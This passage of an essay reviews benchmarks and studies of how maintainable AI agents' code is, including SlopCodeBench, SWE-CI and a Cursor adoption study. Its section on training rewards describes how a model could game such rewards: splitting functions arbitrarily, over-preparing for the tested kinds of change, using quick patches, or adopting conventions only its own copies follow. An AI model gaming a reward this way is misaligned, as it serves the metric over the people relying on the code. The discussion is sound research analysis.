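| Author of the original program | Successful changes | Lines changed | Lines changed, as a share of the program |
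|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 17.0 | 140% |
| MaintainCoder with GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 19.0 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.5% | 22.6 | 131% |
| MaintainCoder with DeepSeek-V3 | 62.5% | 18.6 | 29% |

Wang and colleagues report improvements of more than 60%, but that figure comes from one set of competition problems. On those problems, 36.7% of changes succeeded with MaintainCoder, compared with 22.7% for the next-best system built on DeepSeek-V3 and 32.8% for plain GPT-4o. The table lists a gain of only three percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.

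The last column is also less impressive than it looks. Dividing the lines changed by the share they represent suggests that MaintainCoder's programs were about 65 lines long, compared with 12 to 17 for the plain models. The maintainer edited about as many lines in both cases, but they made up a smaller share of MaintainCoder's longer programs. The researchers argue that the share is the better guide to maintenance effort, but a model could lower it by writing more code that nobody ever needs to change, and a maintainer might still have to read all of it.

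### Agents that extend their own code

A single change can't show how shortcuts accumulate, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build a program and then extend it several times. The benchmark contains 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its previous reasoning. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the tests are hidden, so the agent has to choose the internal structure itself and build on it at later checkpoints.

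In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add searches by code structure and automatic fixes, and the fifth and last adds three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has extra work at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

The researchers track two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity found in its most complex functions. To calculate it, each function is given a mass, which is its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 12 with 36 lines, and three of complexity 4 with 9 lines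 each. The masses are 72, 12, 12 and 12, so erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. Erosion would be a poor training reward, because cutting the large function in half at an arbitrary point would reduce it to 0.

None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. These tests include all those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint. When only the new tests at each checkpoint are counted, GPT 5.5 passed them all at 28.1% of checkpoints.

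Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, because the agent never wrote a shared helper.

For comparison, the researchers sampled the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. Agents' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, while the latest versions of the human projects averaged 0.19 and 0.34. These differences are large, but the researchers chose some of the wasteful patterns because they had seen agents produce them, which biases the comparison in favour of people. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, but much more slowly. That difference in speed is harder to interpret because a checkpoint adds a whole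 feature to a small, new program, while the steps between sampled versions of a mature project can be any size.

The researchers then told three models to avoid a list of bad habits. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Quality still declined by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across the models and two kinds of instruction. At that rate, GPT 5.5's improvement in verbosity equals about eight checkpoints of decline. With the list, however, GPT 5.4's code improved between the first and last checkpoints.

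Erosion barely predicts how hard the next change will be, though it should if good code is code that stays easy to change. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate is −0.02, and with the next checkpoint's cost 0.17. Line count does better, at −0.21 and 0.50, partly because later checkpoints have both longer programs and higher costs. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but well-structured programs also cost more to extend as they grow. Orlanski and colleagues therefore show convincingly that agents' code gets worse in form, but not how much this adds to the cost of later work.

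### Following a real project's history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes future requirements from real projects instead of inventing them. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a project and aims at a version written an average of 233 days later. One agent compares the current code with the later version's tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

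After each round *i*, the code gets a score *a*(*cᵢ*), which is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed. The score is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. The overall *EvoScore* is

Σ γ*ⁱ* *a*(*cᵢ*) / Σ γ*ⁱ*, with γ at least 1.

This reverses ordinary discounting, because later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in all four rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the first agent leads by 0.60 to 0.55. With γ = 2, the second leads by 0.73 to 0.60. The real rankings also shifted as γ rose, with models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek falling and those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen climbing. Discounting makes sense for a firm that pays the costs, since distant changes may never come, but a researcher has reason to give the late rounds more weight because the effects of early decisions appear then.

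Most of the 20 models broke previously working code in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

EvoScore can't separate the quality of the code from the skill of the agent maintaining it. A strong agent can succeed despite having written messy code earlier, and a weak one can fail on code that others would find easy to maintain.

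In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) change only who wrote the earlier code. They delete the bodies of certain functions from a real project and have an agent rewrite them. They keep the result only if it passes the existing tests and doesn't already solve the project's next problem. The same model then attempts that problem twice, once starting from the agent's functions and once from the human originals.

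In 12 of 16 comparisons, covering four models and four benchmarks, the model solved fewer problems when it built on agent code than when it built on human code. The largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%. The model did better with agent code in three comparisons and equally well in one. How complex or long the rewritten functions were didn't explain which cases failed. The clearest warning sign was an agent function that checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the human one, for example by returning an empty value where the original raised an error. A model judge traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference.

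This is the most direct evidence that the earlier code itself makes later work harder. But it probably favours the human code, because the tests for the next problem were written for a project that contained that code. An agent's way of handling errors might be just as sensible and still fail those tests. Models may also have seen the human fix during training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, and that fix works best with the original human code. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old or only slightly newer.

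### Projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks compress months of work into hours. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects over a period of months. These projects had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how the adopters changed with how similar projects without Cursor changed over the same months. If warnings rose by 50% among adopters and by 15% in the other projects, for instance, they would attribute only the excess to Cursor. This assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor.

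Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a static analyser rose by 30% and total cognitive complexity by 42% (given as 25% in the paper's discussion), and both stayed high. Much of this came from having more code. When the researchers adjusted for the amount of code, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity fell to 9%.

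He and colleagues also estimated how much such problems slow a project down. Their coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines it adds in the next month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings cuts them by about 33%. (The paper gives 64.5% and 50.3%, but those are the increases from halving complexity and warnings.) A 42% rise in complexity would then cut output by about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial gain. The researchers suspect that many developers also became frustrated and used Cursor less.

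The study shows that writing code faster can leave a project with more to maintain, but its main measure of speed, lines added, has the same weakness as the weekly forms on Apple's Lisa project. The researchers also couldn't see how much each project used Cursor. Most of the projects that adopted it did so between August 2024 and March 2025, when models were much weaker than today's.

### Later cost as a training reward

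A reward based on how well code holds up under later changes arrives only after those changes are made, so a developer has to pay for all that work to learn whether an early decision was good. One run of GPT 5.5 through SlopCodeBench cost $296. Comparing eight attempts at each problem, as GRPO training might, would cost about $2,400 for a single pass through 36 problems.

The reward is also hard to attribute. If the eighth change goes badly, the cause could be the original design, any of the seven earlier changes, or bad luck. Patel and colleagues swap one piece of code and hold the maintainer fixed, which helps but requires many repetitions. If a maintainer succeeds on 50% of attempts with one version of a program and 55% with another, it takes about 800 attempts with each version for that gap to reach two standard errors. Training can average out some of the noise over many tasks, but the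 signal from any one program is weak.

The changes used in a test are a proxy for the changes people will want. A model trained on MaintainBench's four kinds of change could learn to prepare every program for those four, adding places to plug in new features and extra error handling even for a firm that only ever changes its prices. It might even guess the likely requests and build them in from the start. Drawing changes from real project histories makes guessing harder, but those histories reflect what people asked of the original design, and a different design might have led to different requests.

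Cutting the series short creates another loophole. A maintainer that is rewarded for finishing one change with little effort can use a quick patch that makes the next change harder. Because of these problems, the effort that later changes take is more useful as a held-out measure than as a reward, at least until developers can keep the requests unpredictable and afford to run long series of changes.

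### Whether good code must be readable to people

Suppose an AI maintainer can change the tangled parcel function as easily and safely as the clear one. The two functions would then score the same on a measure of how easily and safely AI maintainers can change code, but any human reviewer would prefer the clear one. Either the measure leaves something out or the reviewer's standard is out of date.

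*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes a position close to the second, arguing that coding agents can replace human inspection. It cites their rise from under 2% to over 70% of tasks solved on versions of SWE-bench in about two years. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores measure whether patches pass tests, and maintainers in the experiment described earlier would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. He and colleagues expect readability to keep mattering unless development becomes fully automatic, with no human review. They also point out that complexity measures were designed for code that people write, so these measures may penalise patterns that machines can check easily.

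Compiled machine code is a precedent for dropping the human standard, since almost nobody reads it. Programmers can ignore it because they keep the source code, which specifies exactly what the program should do, and they trust the compiler to preserve that behaviour. But when someone asks an agent for a program in a few sentences of English, those sentences leave most of its behaviour open. The code is then the only exact record of what the program does, and anyone who wants to know has to read it or trust another system's account of it.

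If people wanted readable code only because it made changes easier, that reason disappears once a capable AI maintains the code, and the human standard should be dropped. This is true of the clerk's script and perhaps of a great deal of ordinary software. But people need to understand some code for other reasons, such as approving an infusion pump or finding out why it gave the wrong dose. A measure of that code should include the effort of understanding it as well as the effort of changing it.

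Clear code can be worth writing even if people rarely have to change it. Suppose an AI maintainer can change either parcel function with 1 unit of effort, while a person needs 10 units for the tangled version and 2 for the clear one. If a person makes one change in twenty, the average effort per change is 1.45 units for the tangled version and 1.05 for the clear one. The clear version is then worth writing if the extra effort of writing it, spread over the later changes, is less than 0.40 units per change.

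So far, the code that suits agents may not be very different from the code that suits people. Patel and colleagues found that agents usually did better on code that people had written, though nobody has shown that its readability was the reason. They did not test how well people maintain agents' code. Training could also increase the difference. If one model writes the code and its reward depends on how well a copy of it makes later changes, nothing discourages conventions that only that model follows easily. The firm would discover this when it switched to another supplier's model. Having people make some of the changes, and models from several families make the rest, would reduce that risk.
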